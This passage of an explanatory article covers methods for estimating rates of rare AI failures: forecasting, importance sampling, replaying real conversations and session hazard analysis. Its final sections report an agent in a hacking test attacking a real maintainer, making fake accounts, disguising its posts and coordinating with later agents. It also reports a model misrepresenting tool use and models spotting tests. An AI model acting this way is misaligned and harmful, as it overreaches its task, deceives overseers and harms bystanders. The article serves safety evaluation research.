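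The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time with 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. These errors concern tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was less than 2 percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of extending the top ten, did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

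Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer would contain the harmful sentence if each prompt was run once. They used 1,000 test prompts to predict this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, and their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance could be high even when no single prompt was very likely to produce the sentence, because many small probabilities add up.

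In a further experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might write for a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model may act differently in a real task than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

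The experiments cover increases of up to about three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion requests would be an increase of six orders, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts. That is reasonable for a stable group of ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts when they find out what works.

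### Estimating how rare a failure is

Repeating prompts often enough to find rare failures takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it answered each one once. With 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

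Their other method, importance sampling, needs less computation. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They then sample answers from the copy and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. For example, if a certain harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance from the original and a 1 in 10 chance from the copy, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an answer. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful. Together they count as 0.05 of an answer, and dividing that by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding no harmful answer.

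In tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed how much exact wording matters. When another model reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent for the worst version. None of the rewordings was meant to trick Phi-4. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when someone else words the same question differently.

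The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues compared its estimates with 10,000 directly sampled answers per question, too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason in writing first.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers. They study two kinds of runaway output, answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. These are costly failures, though usually not dangerous ones. A random process builds prompts from the vocabulary of a small second model, and the researchers then narrow the search in rounds:

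- They collect answers to 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the most extreme answers.
- They make small changes to those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers are at least as extreme as the weakest of the 100.
- They repeat this until enough answers reach the target.

Each round covers a tenth of the probability covered by the one before. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, 41 percent of answers reached the target after three rounds, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. This took 3,700 answers. Simple random sampling would have found only one or two cases in that many. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when set to reason at length, ran to 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting did so on about 1 in 76.

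These probabilities depend heavily on where the prompts come from. A 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model produced overlong answers to 55 percent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9 percent of prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Few users would type prompts like these. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the problem.

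### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating how common a problem will be in ordinary use. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just before an answer from the old model. The new model writes that answer instead. A grading model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

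The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. It was less successful with GPT-5.4, because many rates had hardly changed since the previous model. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

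The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between their test setup and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

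The method can't reliably estimate how often very rare failures happen. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it appeared once, the estimated rate would be ten times too high. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This could improve estimates of rare failures while keeping the prompts realistic, but it would still miss failures that happen only when people use a new model in new ways.

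Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests, which is one advantage of using them in evaluations. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests and mistook 5 percent of real conversations for tests. It labeled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

### Why red-teaming gives no rate

In red-teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. If a red team gets 30 harmful answers from 1,000 attempts, that 3 percent rate doesn't estimate how often users will get one, because the team chose prompts it expected to work. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place.

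OpenAI's results suggest that difficult prompts can reveal little about ordinary use. Its "challenging prompts" are real ones that made earlier models misbehave. When Williams and colleagues used them to predict whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common, they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions from replayed conversations were right 92 percent of the time on the same types of content.

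Red-teaming is still the better tool when someone will deliberately look for the weakness. A determined attacker does not pick prompts at random, so whether a working prompt exists may matter more than how common such prompts are.

### The first failure in a session

So far, the unit has been a single answer. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a person may talk to a chatbot for months. The tools that Clark and colleagues described for cancer patients also work here. The event is now the first harmful action. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n steps without a failure is

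(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent per step, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000.

This kind of analysis accounts for sessions that end early. Suppose 100 conversations begin. Two fail within ten turns, 58 end safely at turn ten, and 40 continue, of which four fail by turn twenty. Simply counting failures gives a rate of 6 percent. But the chance of surviving the first ten turns is 98 percent, and the chance of surviving the next ten is 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. A conversation that lasts twenty turns therefore has about a 12 percent chance of failing, twice the simple rate.

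Splitting a task into fresh sessions reduces failures only if the hazard rises during a session. If the hazard is constant, splitting a task of 1,000 steps into two sessions doesn't change the chance of a failure. If it is 0.05 percent per step for the first 500 steps and 0.15 percent per step after that, the chance of a failure over 1,000 steps is 63 percent, but two fresh sessions of 500 steps would cut it to 39 percent.

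It is hard to tell whether safeguards weaken as sessions get longer. Anthropic found that the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview tended to occur in long working sessions. But long sessions contain more steps, so they would include more failures even if the hazard at each step stayed constant. They also tend to involve harder tasks, and the difficulty may cause the failures. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That isn't strong evidence against a rising hazard, because their conversations could already contain many turns before the answer they replaced. A better experiment would give the same model the same task and vary only the length of the session before it.

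All these calculations become unreliable when failures have a common cause. Two models can both fail on one request in a million on average, but for different reasons. The first has that chance of failing on each request, independently of the others. The second has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it fail on one request in 10,000, and otherwise never fails. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent for the first model but only about 1 percent for the second. If the second model does have the flaw, it will fail about 100 times. Multiplying chances as if its failures were independent would overstate the chance of any failure and badly understate how many could occur together.

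### From one incident to a rate

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs and found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs.

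The actions affected nine of the 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. They were not, because one agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The actions were also clustered, and most came from a single line of activity. If the 17 actions had fallen at random among the 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs on average instead of nine. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered using a new identity. An analysis that stopped at the first failure would have missed this escalation.

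A single attack is too little evidence to estimate a rate, so AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the moment when the model was about to submit the code, gave it a summary of its work so far, and let it continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the internet's responses. They could then repeat the same moment many times, changing one thing at a time.

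Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample when the summary included up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with an interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent).

When the researchers instead asked Mythos 5 about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A test made of such questions would have been much more reassuring than the replays. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on multiple-choice answers.

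The replays also provide some evidence of change within a session. The further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This result comes from one task and concerns what the model said rather than how often it attacked, but we would expect it if safeguards weakened as the work went on.

The replay rates apply only to a model already on the verge of attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how often models reach that point. Each challenge begins with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

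| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The incident was evidently not a fluke for Mythos 5. But the 60 percent rate comes from situations designed to resemble the incident, with the safeguards against hacking off. To estimate how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary work, we would also need to know how often ordinary work leads to such situations.

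The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, so it might deliver one where attacking is easier. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different problem, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the replies it received were fabricated.

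A model may also have recorded no attacks by chance. The 0.3 percent rate for Mythos 5.1 suggests about 300 runs per model. Even if those runs were independent, no attacks in 300 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1 percent.
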